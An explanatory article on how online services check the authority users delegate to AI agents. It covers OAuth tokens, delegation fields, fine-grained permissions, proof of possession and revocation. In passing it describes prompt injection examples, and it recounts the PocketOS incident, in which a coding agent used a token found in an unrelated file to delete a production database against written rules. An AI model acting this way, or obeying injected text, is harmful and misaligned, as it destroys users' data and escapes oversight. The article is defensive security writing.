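# How online services verify the authority given to AI agents, and why common delegation standards spread slowly

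## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority, and who checks it?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs. People and companies use agents to answer mail, change customer records and buy things, often inside someone's account. To act there, an agent needs authority, which is the account owner's permission to do certain things. The company that hosts the account has to check whether the owner gave that permission and what it covers.

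Websites have dealt with a version of this problem since the 2000s, when people first wanted one site to fetch their data from another. Agents mostly reuse the standards that grew out of it, but their instructions can be less clear. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, points out that ordinary applications act on clicks and form entries, each a fairly clear record of what a person wanted. An agent may have to work out what it is allowed to do from only a sentence, a scanned invoice or a forwarded email thread.

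### The parties

Suppose Dana wants to take a train at the weekend. She asks an AI agent to buy one ticket before Friday at 18:00, for at most 120 euros, from rail.example, an imaginary railway's online shop.

Most of the parties to this errand already have names in OAuth, the common web standard that allows a user to let one application use their account at another without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines the version now in general use.

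| Party | What it does | In Dana's case | Name in OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Gives the agent authority | Dana | Resource owner |
| Agent | Makes the request on the user's behalf | The software that looks for a fare and buys it | Client |
| Agent platform | Runs the agent | The AI company whose product Dana uses | Client |
| Authorization server | Applies the service's rules and issues evidence of permission | A login and approval system that rail.example trusts | Authorization server |
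| Service | Receives the request and decides whether to honour it | rail.example | Resource server |

The agent and its platform share one role because an application in 2012 did what its developer had written, so there was little reason to distinguish the two. The authorization server may belong to the service or to a separate organisation. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, compares the authorization server to a passport office, which issues a document, and the service to a bouncer, who checks the document and still applies the house rules.

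### Who is calling, and what may it do?

Authentication establishes who a party is, and authorization determines what that party may do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) add auditability in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, an earlier paper with the same lead author as the white paper. They use the term to mean that everyone involved can inspect the claims and credentials and confirm that nobody has altered them.

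rail.example might be certain that a request comes from Dana's agent but not know whether Dana would let it spend 300 euros. South describes two acts of authentication: the service must confirm that the agent software is what it claims to be, and that the human is who she claims to be and meant to grant these particular permissions. The service needs both before it can decide what South regards as the central question for any service, whether this agent may do this thing for this person now.

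### Passwords, tokens and signatures

Dana could give the agent her password, but Hardt lists several problems with this. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access to the account than it needs, and keeps that access until the password changes. Dana cannot cut off one application without changing the password, which cuts off all of them. A break-in at any one application exposes the password and everything it protects.

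OAuth uses a token instead of a password. A token is a piece of data, usually signed, that an agent presents as evidence of what it may do. Some tokens are just reference numbers that the service uses to look up the permission elsewhere. Others contain the permission itself and need protection against forgery.

A digital signature lets anyone check that a token came from the signer and hasn't been changed. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signature is a long number that the signer computes from the secret key and the token's contents. Anyone with the public key can test whether the number fits the contents. If a thief changes a single character, such as a 1 to a 9 in a price limit, the test fails, and the thief cannot compute a new number that fits without the secret key.

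A token contains a few labelled fields. The issuer is the party that signed the token, and the service must decide whether to trust it. The audience is the service the token is meant for, and any other service should reject the token. The scope lists the actions the token permits. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an extension of OAuth by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, leaves the meaning of scope names to each service, so "orders" at one shop may cover something different at another. Most tokens also carry an expiry time.

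### An ordinary consent

Hardt's own example of OAuth at work is a person who lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. Connecting an agent to a railway account takes the same steps. Suppose that rail.example runs its own authorization server:

1. The agent platform sends Dana's browser to the authorization server, with a request that names the platform and the scope it wants, for instance "tickets:buy".
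2. Dana logs in there. The platform never sees her password.
3. The authorization server shows her who is asking and for what, and she approves.
4. The authorization server sends her browser back to the platform with a short code.
5. The platform trades the code for an access token. It does this directly with the authorization server, so the token does not pass through Dana's browser, where other software might pick it up.
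6. The agent attaches the token to its requests. rail.example checks the token and, if it is valid, does what the agent asks.

The resulting token has rail.example's authorization server as its issuer, rail.example's booking system as its audience and "tickets:buy" as its scope.

Many agents go through much the same routine using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The protocol was introduced by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and its documentation compares it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same plug. Without such a connection, according to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025), people end up copying text by hand between a chat window and their documents or message threads. To accept agents this way, a service sets up an MCP server, which is its end of the connection.

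The first design of MCP had no authentication, as South recounts. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a protected MCP server acts as the service in OAuth. It refuses an agent that arrives without a token and directs it to the right authorization server. The user then approves in a browser, as Dana did, and the MCP server must reject any token issued for another recipient. All of this is optional, though, so a service can comply with MCP without checking anyone's authority.

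### Impersonation and delegation

When an agent uses Dana's account, it matters whether it acts as Dana or under its own identity on her behalf. Jones and colleagues call the first impersonation and the second delegation. Under impersonation, the agent uses Dana's login or a token that names only her, so the service cannot distinguish the agent from Dana. Under delegation, the agent has limited authority of its own, and the service can identify both Dana and the agent acting for her.

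In the token, the difference comes down to one field. Jones and colleagues print an example of each kind. Both contain an issuer, an audience, an expiry time, a scope and a subject, which is the person whose rights are in use. The delegation token has an additional field called "act", for actor, with the name of whoever is doing the acting. If Dana's agent bought a ticket on Thursday evening, rail.example's log might look like this:

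| Log entry | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Thursday, 20:14 | Thursday, 20:14 |
| Account | Dana | Dana |
| Acting party | Dana | Agent 4471 at Dana's agent platform |
| Action | Bought one ticket, 94 euros | Bought one ticket, 94 euros |

If Dana complains on Saturday that she never bought a ticket, rail.example cannot tell from the impersonation log whether she bought it herself and forgot, her agent bought it, or a thief bought it with her password.

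An ordinary OAuth token often falls between the two. It may carry a client identifier that lets rail.example identify the application making the request. But all of an agent platform's customers may share the same identifier, and South considers it too uninformative to serve as an agent's identity. South adds that services currently often log an agent's calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own.

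Agents that operate a web browser, clicking and typing on pages made for people, are the clearest case of impersonation. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose built-in agent can shop on Amazon inside a customer's own account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to keep to the public parts of the site. In a US lawsuit, Amazon alleged that Comet did neither and that Amazon could not tell Comet's activity from a human customer's, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction.

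An appeals court vacated it on August 4. The judges held that it was the user who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the agent's help, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The ruling relied heavily on Comet's design. Comet sent screenshots from the customer's machine to Perplexity and got instructions back, so Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's directly. A court might rule differently on an agent with a different design or more autonomy. The ruling also covers only anti-hacking law at a preliminary stage, and Amazon may still argue breach of its terms of service. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that in September Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

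GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, keeps records that name both the agent and the person who gave it a task. Its Copilot agent writes code in the background, and each change it commits lists Copilot as the author and the person as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The log fields in GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, a guide for large customers, mark the actor as an AI agent, identify its work session, and name the person who started it. This is easier for GitHub than it would be for rail.example, because GitHub runs both the agent and the service, while rail.example would have to rely on information from an agent run by someone else.

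### What rail.example would have to know

South and colleagues call delegation authenticated when a third party can verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts on behalf of a specific human user, and that it has been granted the permissions it needs for specific actions. They propose three tokens. The first describes the user and is the same kind used for everyday logins. The second describes the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can set limits and an expiry time.

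The permission Dana gave is broader than the limits she set. On the consent screen she approved "tickets:buy", which covers a 94-euro ticket on Thursday but also a 300-euro ticket, and ten more tickets the week after if the token is still valid. She typed her limits (one ticket, 120 euros, Friday at 18:00) into a chat window at the agent platform, and rail.example never received them.

South and colleagues discuss a similar purchase, a flight. A user could put card details in the agent's instructions and tell it to keep to a budget, but the safety of the purchase would then depend entirely on the agent's reliability and its resistance to attack. They would rather have the agent buy from a booking service that stores the card securely and can enforce an explicit spending limit. The service must then receive that limit in a form it can trust.

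In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST raised a broader form of this problem in a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST asked companies and researchers how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and took comments until April 2. The proposed project would start with agents inside enterprises, where there is more control over the agents and the systems they use, and would leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. Dana's agent belongs to this second group from rail.example's point of view.

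Dana has allowed an AI agent to buy one train ticket for at most 120 euros before Friday at 18:00. On Thursday evening, the agent asks rail.example for one ticket at 94 euros. How can rail.example know that Dana gave the agent this permission?

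## Why are controls inside the agent's own software not enough?

The agent platform has Dana's instructions, so its software could hold the agent to one ticket, 120 euros and Friday at 18:00. The railway, rail.example, could then honour any request that arrives with a valid token, without knowing her instructions. A limit enforced by the software running the agent is called a framework-level control. There are several kinds, and they can prevent some mistakes that a service could not detect.

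### Controls on the user's side

The simplest control is a written instruction. A developer or user tells the model in ordinary language what to avoid, and the model usually follows it. Instructions can cover things that are awkward to code, such as "don't book a train that gets in after the last bus". But the model processes them as text alongside the rest of its input, some of which may come from an attacker.

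Prompt injection is an attack in which hostile text redirects an agent. For example, a page of travel tips might contain a hidden instruction to buy a ticket for a stranger. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that these attacks are hard to prevent because a language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data or training models to give it less weight. David C doubts that anyone will ever rule them out, and advises designers to constrain the system's actions with rules that do not depend on the model.

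A tool list is a rule of this kind. The framework offers the agent certain tools, and ordinary code refuses everything else. The code can also inspect the details of each call. Progent, a research system surveyed in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), tests every proposed call against set conditions and requires approval before anyone loosens them. ToolFence, another system in the survey, checks where sensitive values came from and whether the calls stay within a budget. A check like this could block a 300-euro purchase however persuasive the injected text was.

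An approval prompt asks the user before the agent acts. It suits rare and serious actions, because the user knows what she wanted. It works less well when prompts are frequent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stopped paying close attention. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Still, in August 2026 Anthropic made automatic screening the default on several plans, and reported that it did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. NIST's *Back to the Future* compares the problem of too many prompts to a login attack in which a thief sends someone sign-in requests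 until the person approves one.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because each new capability has to be configured. A gateway is separate software between the agent and outside services, and it can hold the credentials so that the agent never sees them. In SUDP, a design that Zhou and Zhang describe, a custodian keeps the credentials, confirms that the user approved the exact operation, and then carries it out. This gives strong protection if the agent is misled, because it has no password or token to give away, but only if every route to the service goes through the gateway.

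### What the service can see

rail.example cannot tell whether any of these controls exist. It receives a request with a token attached. The platform behind the request may have a careful spending check or none, and a thief's script could send exactly the same thing. The platform could add a note that Dana clicked "approve", but then rail.example would be taking the platform's word for it.

An audit would help only a little. The railway might inspect one large platform under a contract, but it cannot inspect every program a customer might run, and Dana could change an agent on her own laptop the day after the inspection. NIST notes that companies have little or no control over the identity of agents that consumers bring. Banks that receive requests from each other's agents would have the same problem. For them, *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes signed evidence that one bank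 can verify without trusting the other's internal systems.

### Credentials outside the framework

A tool list governs the tools that the framework runs. A credential, unless the service restricts it, works wherever someone can send it from.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, learned that controls inside an agent's own software are not enough on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. The company was using the programming tool Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, for a routine job in a test copy of its systems. Its founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for a Railway token and found one in a file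 unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one request, and the live database and its backups were gone nine seconds later.

Written rules barred the agent from running destructive commands that nobody had asked for, but Railway did not know about those rules. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the request carried a valid token, so Railway's API (the interface through which programs send it requests) carried it out as it would a request from a customer's own script. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Farrant (2026), in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology*. On Saturday morning, drivers came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS used a three-month-old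 copy of the data and worked on rebuilding the rest from payment records and emails until Railway recovered the data.

Railway could have prevented the deletion by comparing the requested action with the token's purpose. A token that allowed only domain changes could not have deleted storage, whatever led the agent to send the request. Crane and Railway disagree about how far PocketOS could have limited its token. Crane writes that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the token creation steps did not make this choice obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for OAuth, which Railway meant for outside applications. A token limited to the live project might therefore still have deleted the database.

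The API lacked a second safeguard. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the API deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. That delay would have saved the database even though the token had excessive permissions.

Cursor could also have stopped this deletion with an approval prompt or a sandbox that kept the agent out of unrelated files. But the token would have remained in its file, and any other program that found it could have used it with the same permissions.

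*The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), a study for the identity company Okta, examined the settings files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code, where users often keep keys in plain text. By default, any user of the same computer could read these files. The study also examined the plugins that connect outside security products to Microsoft's Security Copilot. Three quarters supported API keys, fixed strings that typically work for a long time, and a fifth supported a username and password. Only 5% supported OAuth. Okta has an interest in the finding because it sells products that replace such keys, but it took the plugin figures from public files on GitHub.

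The attackers in the Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025 did not need an agent, because they had stolen OAuth tokens. Customers of Drift, an AI chatbot for sales and marketing, had given it these tokens so that it could work in their accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Intruders entered the development platform of Salesloft, the company behind Drift, between March and June and stole the tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

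Larsen, Lin and colleagues reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), that from about 8 to 18 August the thieves exported large amounts of data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The thieves also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. The thefts affected more than 700 organisations, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). Larsen and colleagues traced the problem to the stolen tokens, not to a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Any limits that Drift's software placed on its chatbot made no difference, because the thieves sent their own requests.

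Okta was a Drift customer too, and the thieves tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), they failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. Real incidents rarely offer such a close comparison. The thieves used tokens from the same theft at the same service, but got nothing where the service also checked the network address. Okta is describing its own defences, but it matched the failed attempts against the list of attackers' addresses that Google had published.

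Okta adds that many services do not offer this check. It also recommends proof of possession, which requires whoever presents a token to show that they hold a secret key tied to it. This requirement would have stopped the Drift thieves unless they had also stolen the keys. It might have done little to protect PocketOS, where the agent ran on the user's own machine and could perhaps have used the key along with the token.

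The Drift case also shows a weakness of gateways. Drift held credentials for hundreds of customers and used them on the customers' behalf, much as a gateway does. Keeping credentials in a gateway puts them out of the agent's reach, but it also creates a store of credentials for thieves to target.

### One service, many sets of rules

Even if every platform kept its credentials safe, rail.example would still deal with many platforms, and their approval rules could differ. One may ask Dana before every purchase, and another only above 200 euros. If the railway relied on these checks, its protection against unwanted purchases would depend on the software each customer used, and customers annoyed by the prompts could switch to a platform with fewer.

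Winterford and colleagues compared two ways to connect agents to Atlassian, which makes the workplace programs Jira and Confluence. Volunteers had written a connector that ran on the user's computer. It used a password if its settings contained one, otherwise a token, and OAuth only if it had neither. Its developers openly put convenience ahead of security. Atlassian later opened its own MCP server, which accepted only OAuth and only AI applications on an approved list, regardless of which agent the user preferred.

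The official server's rules were uniform but broad. In mid-2025, it gave an agent access to everything its user could reach, and an administrator could not let agents edit Confluence pages while keeping them out of Jira. A service that enforces the rules itself can apply narrower ones, but only if someone writes them.

### The one place every request must pass

In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder describe the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They picture a wall around each object, with a single door and a guard who needs a reliable way to identify the source of every request. They also caution designers about reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permission may have changed since.

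Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about computers shared by several people, where one system could check every program's access to every file. No single system can check every request that agents send to services on the internet. But rail.example can check every request for its own bookings, because anyone who wants a ticket from its system has to send it a request, whatever software they use, if any. The agent platform can check only the requests that pass through it.

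A service also has to protect every way into its own systems. Railway's website and API both gave access to the same storage, but only the website had the 48-hour delay. Okta describes a similar gap in company logins. Many companies have staff sign in to applications through a central system, called an identity provider, where the company can set strict rules. Those rules don't apply when someone signs in to an application directly, as some accounts allow. In 2024, attackers used stolen passwords against dozens of customers of Snowflake, a data storage company. Many of the customers' accounts required no second proof of identity, because they were not connected to the central login or had a way around it.

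Checking every request is still not enough if the system checks the wrong party's permissions. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates program code, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system checked the request, confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and let it overwrite the records.

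The compiler had the customer's authority for the output and Tymshare's for the statistics, but no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy and favours capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing records could not have supplied one for them.

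An agent that reads a stranger's text while it holds Dana's authority is in much the same position. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because programmers can repair a compiler but have found no equivalent repair for a model. rail.example could therefore check every request properly and still sell a ticket that the agent requested only because of an injected sentence. But it can limit the loss. If the token covers one ticket for at most 120 euros, a confused agent can waste no more than that, whereas a token for "tickets:buy" sets no limit. Saltzer and Schroeder accordingly pair complete mediation with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the authority its job requires.

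### Who knows what the task is?

However, rail.example cannot check whether a ticket is the one Dana wants. Only the user's side has the conversation in which she said she is visiting her sister, so a cheap ticket to the wrong town would pass every test the railway could apply.

Zhou and Zhang give several examples that support this objection. An agent asked for a report might process the records on the user's own computer, or send a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. Every step of the second plan may have valid permission, so only someone who can compare the two plans will notice that it was unnecessary. In another example, a trusted directory lists Alice as the approved recipient of the report, while a document the agent retrieved contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The mail service receives both addresses without their sources. Software on the user's side, such as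 the research system CaMeL, can track where each address came from and apply a rule about which sources may supply one.

Their mail example also shows how this knowledge gets lost. The user permits the agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the software records both limits correctly. It then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service can check that credential without error and still deliver anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang conclude that the service must receive the missing limits, or that something must enforce them before the request gets there. They express the general requirement in set notation, which in simplified form is:

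what the credentials and checks allow ⊆ what the user approved

The symbol means that everything on the left must also be on the right. A spending check at Dana's agent platform can satisfy this as long as the platform handles every request. If the token leaks, someone can use it without going through the platform's check, and the left side grows to include everything "tickets:buy" permits. A price limit inside the token would still apply if rail.example enforces it.

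The objection is therefore right about who should set the limits, but it does not follow that the same party should be the only one to enforce them. The user's side has to turn Dana's words into limits and ask for a token no broader than those limits. The service can then enforce the ones it is able to test:

| Part of Dana's errand | Who can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| At most 120 euros | rail.example | It knows the price of the ticket |
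| Only one ticket | rail.example | It can count earlier purchases under the same permission |
| Before Friday at 18:00 | rail.example | It knows when the request arrived |
| A train that suits her weekend | Agent platform | It has the conversation with Dana |
| No orders from strangers' text | Agent platform | It can trace what the agent read |

The platform should still check the price, since it can catch an error before any request goes out. Some limits also can't be enforced by one service alone. If Dana let the agent shop at two railways, neither could count the other's sales, so the platform would have to track the total.

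Dana may also want to keep her spending limit private from the seller. A shop that knows she will pay 120 euros has less incentive to offer her a ticket for 94. She might accept that risk at a railway with published fares but not at a shop that sets a different price for each customer. At that kind of shop, the platform would have to enforce her exact limit, and the token could carry a higher limit that protects her from the worst losses.

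## What must a service check when an agent presents a token?

Before rail.example can enforce a price limit inside a token, it has to establish that the token is genuine, current and meant for its own booking system. Here is a token that its authorization server might issue for Dana's errand, decoded into readable form, with agents.example as her agent platform:

```
Header
{ "typ": "at+jwt", "alg": "RS256", "kid": "key-7" }

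Contents
{
  "iss": "https://login.rail.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.rail.example",
  "iat": "Thursday 20:10",
  "exp": "Thursday 20:20",
  "jti": "token-90317",
  "sub": "dana-5821",
  "act": { "iss": "https://agents.example", "sub": "agent-4471" },
  "client_id": "agents-example",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "ticket_purchase",
    "actions": ["buy"],
    "permission": "P-318",
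    "max_tickets": 1,
    "max_total_eur": 120,
    "buy_before": "Friday 18:00"
  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "f7Qx...9aLw" }
}
```

A real token is one long string with the signature at the end, and it gives its issue and expiry times ("iat" and "exp") in seconds since the start of 1970. This format is called JSON Web Token, or JWT. The original OAuth standard did not specify a token format, and many companies arrived at similar designs with different names for the same fields. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci) set out a common list of fields and the checks a service must make on them.

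### Signature, issuer, audience and expiry

rail.example starts from its own settings, which list the authorization servers it trusts. Each of these servers publishes its public keys at a fixed address, and the railway downloads them from there. The "kid" field in the token is only a label that shows which of the published keys to use. The railway must not accept a key that arrives with the token, because a forger could sign a token with a key of his own and enclose the matching public key.

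Once rail.example has the right key, it checks the token's signature using the algorithm named in the "alg" field. The JWT format also allows an "alg" value of "none", which means the token has no signature, but Bertocci requires services to reject such tokens.

The service must check that the "typ" field identifies the token as an access token. An authorization server may use the same keys to sign ID tokens, which look very similar but only prove that someone logged in. Without this check, a service could mistake proof of Dana's login for permission to spend her money. The check does not help if a key leaks. Bertocci points out that services cannot tell which published key belongs to which kind of token, so they must accept them all. A thief who steals any one of them can forge access tokens.

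The railway then checks that the issuer ("iss") exactly matches the name of the authorization server whose key it used. The audience ("aud") must include the railway's booking system. The current time must be earlier than the expiry time, although a service may allow a few minutes' leeway because computer clocks differ. If any of these checks fails, rail.example refuses the request with the error "invalid_token".

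### Dana and agent 4471

rail.example can now use the "sub" and "act" fields to look up Dana and the agent acting for her. It can refuse the request if Dana has closed her account or the railway has blocked this agent.

Jones and colleagues note that a service may need both the actor's name and the issuer of that name to identify the actor, because another platform might have its own agent 4471. Only identifying details belong inside "act". An expiry time there would have no meaning, so the railway uses the one in the main part of the token. If the task has passed through several agents, the earlier ones appear in further "act" fields nested inside the first, but the service must base its decision on the current agent.

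To get such a token, the agent platform sends the authorization server one token that represents Dana and another that represents the agent. Dana's token may contain a "may_act" field naming a party allowed to act for her, which the server can compare with the agent's token. If the platform sends only Dana's token, the result is impersonation. Even when it sends both, the server decides whether to name both parties in the token it issues. So a token without an "act" field doesn't prove that Dana made the request herself.

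Some designs put the agent in a different field. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) puts the user in "sub" and the agent in "client_id", and requires each agent to have its own identifier. Its authors work at OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, among others. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working proposal that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards.

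In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, another Internet-Draft, McGuinness (2026) argues that the existing standards supply the parts but no consistent way to combine them across different kinds of token. They also lack a way to mark whether an actor is an AI agent or some other program. For now, rail.example has to find out from each issuer which field holds the agent's name. If it looks only at "act" and the issuer uses "client_id", its records will show Dana acting alone.

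### One ticket, at most 120 euros

The railway next compares the permission with the request. With a plain scope such as "tickets:buy", it can only confirm that the agent is buying a ticket. It could create a scope for "one ticket, at most 120 euros", but it would then need a separate scope for every combination of price limit and number of tickets a customer might want.

In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell consider scopes sufficient for a fixed permission, such as reading a profile, but not for one such as transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. They add a field called "authorization_details", which holds a list of permissions. Each permission has a type, which determines the other fields it may contain. In their main example, a payment app asks for permission to send 123.50 euros to a named merchant at a given account number.

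For Dana's ticket, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The agent platform turns her instructions into the fields in the token above and sends them to the authorization server.
2. The server compares them with its definition of "ticket_purchase". It must refuse any field it does not know, so a misspelled price limit produces an error and not a token without a limit.
3. The server shows Dana the details and asks her to approve them. The 120-euro limit now appears on the railway's own consent screen as well as in her chat window.
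4. The server puts the approved details into the token, where its signature protects them.
5. rail.example compares them with each request.

The details in step 1 usually travel through Dana's browser, where someone could alter them. If tampering is a concern, Lodderstedt and colleagues advise platforms to sign the request or send it directly to the authorization server.

The price and the deadline are easy to check. The limit of one ticket is harder, because a token does not change when someone uses it, so rail.example has to keep its own count of tickets bought. It has to keep that count under permission P-318, which stays the same at each renewal. This token expires after ten minutes and the platform will then ask for another with a new number, so a count kept by token would allow a second ticket. The railway should also reserve the purchase against the count before it charges Dana's card.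 Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, it could read the count as zero for both.

The names of these limits are specific to rail.example. Lodderstedt and colleagues define a few common fields, such as actions, locations and kinds of data, but none for a price, a quantity or a deadline. Another railway might use a different name for its price limit and exclude booking fees from it. There is also no general method for deciding whether one permission is narrower than another, because "write" includes "read" at some services but not at others.

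Even the common fields can grant more than a user intended. A permission that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data "contacts" and "photos" allows both actions on both kinds of data. An app that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to ask for two separate permissions.

An agent that has never dealt with rail.example therefore needs a way to learn what it can ask for. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), an Internet-Draft from Raiffeisen Bank International, states that the Rich Authorization Requests standard defines no machine-readable description of permission types, so developers have to agree on them separately. The draft proposes descriptions that software could look up. Without such descriptions, Rich Authorization Requests are better suited to a service and a platform that have already worked together than to an agent shopping at an unfamiliar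 site.

### Proof that the sender holds the key

A thief with a copy of the token would also pass all of these checks. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares a bearer token to cash, because anyone who holds it can use it. This is why the thieves in the Salesloft Drift case could use stolen tokens at Salesforce.

The "cnf" field in Dana's token is meant to prevent this. It holds a fingerprint of a public key, and only the agent platform has the matching secret key. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues describe a way to check that the sender has the secret key. When the platform first asks for the token, it signs a short message with the secret key and includes the public key. The authorization server then ties the token to that public key.

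From then on, the platform attaches a new signed proof to every request. The proof contains the request's address and method (such as POST, which sends data), the time, a unique number and a hash of the token (a fingerprint computed from its text). Then rail.example checks the signature with the public key in the proof and compares the proof's contents with the request it received.

The service must also check that the key enclosed in the proof matches the token. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes this step as matching the key's fingerprint against the "jkt" value under "cnf" in the token. A thief who creates a new key pair and signs a proof with it will produce a valid signature, but the new key's fingerprint will not match.

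A thief might instead copy a whole request, including the proof. To block this, rail.example can accept only recent proofs and reject any whose unique number it has already seen. It can also send the platform an unpredictable value to include in the next proof, so that an attacker who briefly gets into the platform's software can't prepare proofs with future dates and use them later.

DPoP does not help while an attacker controls the software that uses the key, because he can make that software sign whatever he wants. Fett and colleagues treat this attack as outside the scope of their design.

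DPoP also leaves the body of the request unsigned. Orders for a 94-euro ticket and a 118-euro ticket go to the same address by the same method, so the same proof would be valid for either. Encryption normally protects the order on its way to the railway. But Kasselman and colleagues point out that encrypted connections often end at an intermediate machine, such as a load balancer, which opens a new connection onward. Faulty or malicious software on that machine could change the order without invalidating the proof.

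*OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of proof, based on a general standard for signing web requests. The signature covers the method, the full address and the token. The proposal recommends that the platform also add and sign a hash of any request body, so that a change from 94 to 118 euros would make the check fail. A service may require this.

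The proposal would give services a second option that is meant to complement DPoP, and a note in the July 2026 version acknowledges that developers will need guidance on when to use each. Richer (2021) posted a first version under the same title in June. When the IETF's OAuth group considered adopting it that October, one participant objected in the mailing list thread *Call for Adoption* that the group did not need a more complicated draft for a problem that another draft was already solving. The proposal expired in December. Flanagan reports that the group discussed the revived version on 14 September 2026, but cautions that discussion does not make a proposal a standard.

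### Withdrawn permission

Dana can withdraw her permission at the authorization server at any time, but this does not change the token that the agent platform already holds. Its signature is still valid and its expiry time is the same, so a service that checks only the token cannot detect the withdrawal.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes an alternative, in which the service sends the token to the authorization server and asks whether it is valid. If it is, the server replies `"active": true` and may include the scope, the user and the expiry time. Otherwise it replies `"active": false` without giving a reason. The service has to identify itself first, because an attacker could otherwise submit guesses until one worked. This method also suits tokens that are only reference numbers and contain nothing to check.

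With introspection, the authorization server does much of the checking. It must test the token's signature and expiry time, and whether the token is valid at the service that sent the query. If it skips one of these checks, the service may accept a bad token. Introspection also adds a message to every request, and the railway could not sell to agents while the authorization server was down. Whoever runs that server would also see when Dana's agent used the token, which Dana might mind if it were a separate company.

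A service may reduce traffic by keeping an answer about a token and reusing it for a while. Richer warns that a revoked token can still work during that time.

Dana's token runs from 20:10 to 20:20. Suppose that she accepts a lift from a friend and withdraws her permission at 20:12, before the agent has bought anything. How long the token still works depends on how rail.example checks it:

| Method | Token can work until | Delay after revocation |
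|---|---|---|
| Local check | 20:20 | 8 minutes |
| Local check with two minutes' leeway | 20:22 | 10 minutes |
| Introspection, with answers kept for three minutes | 20:15 at the latest | Up to 3 minutes |
| Introspection at every request | 20:12 | Almost none |

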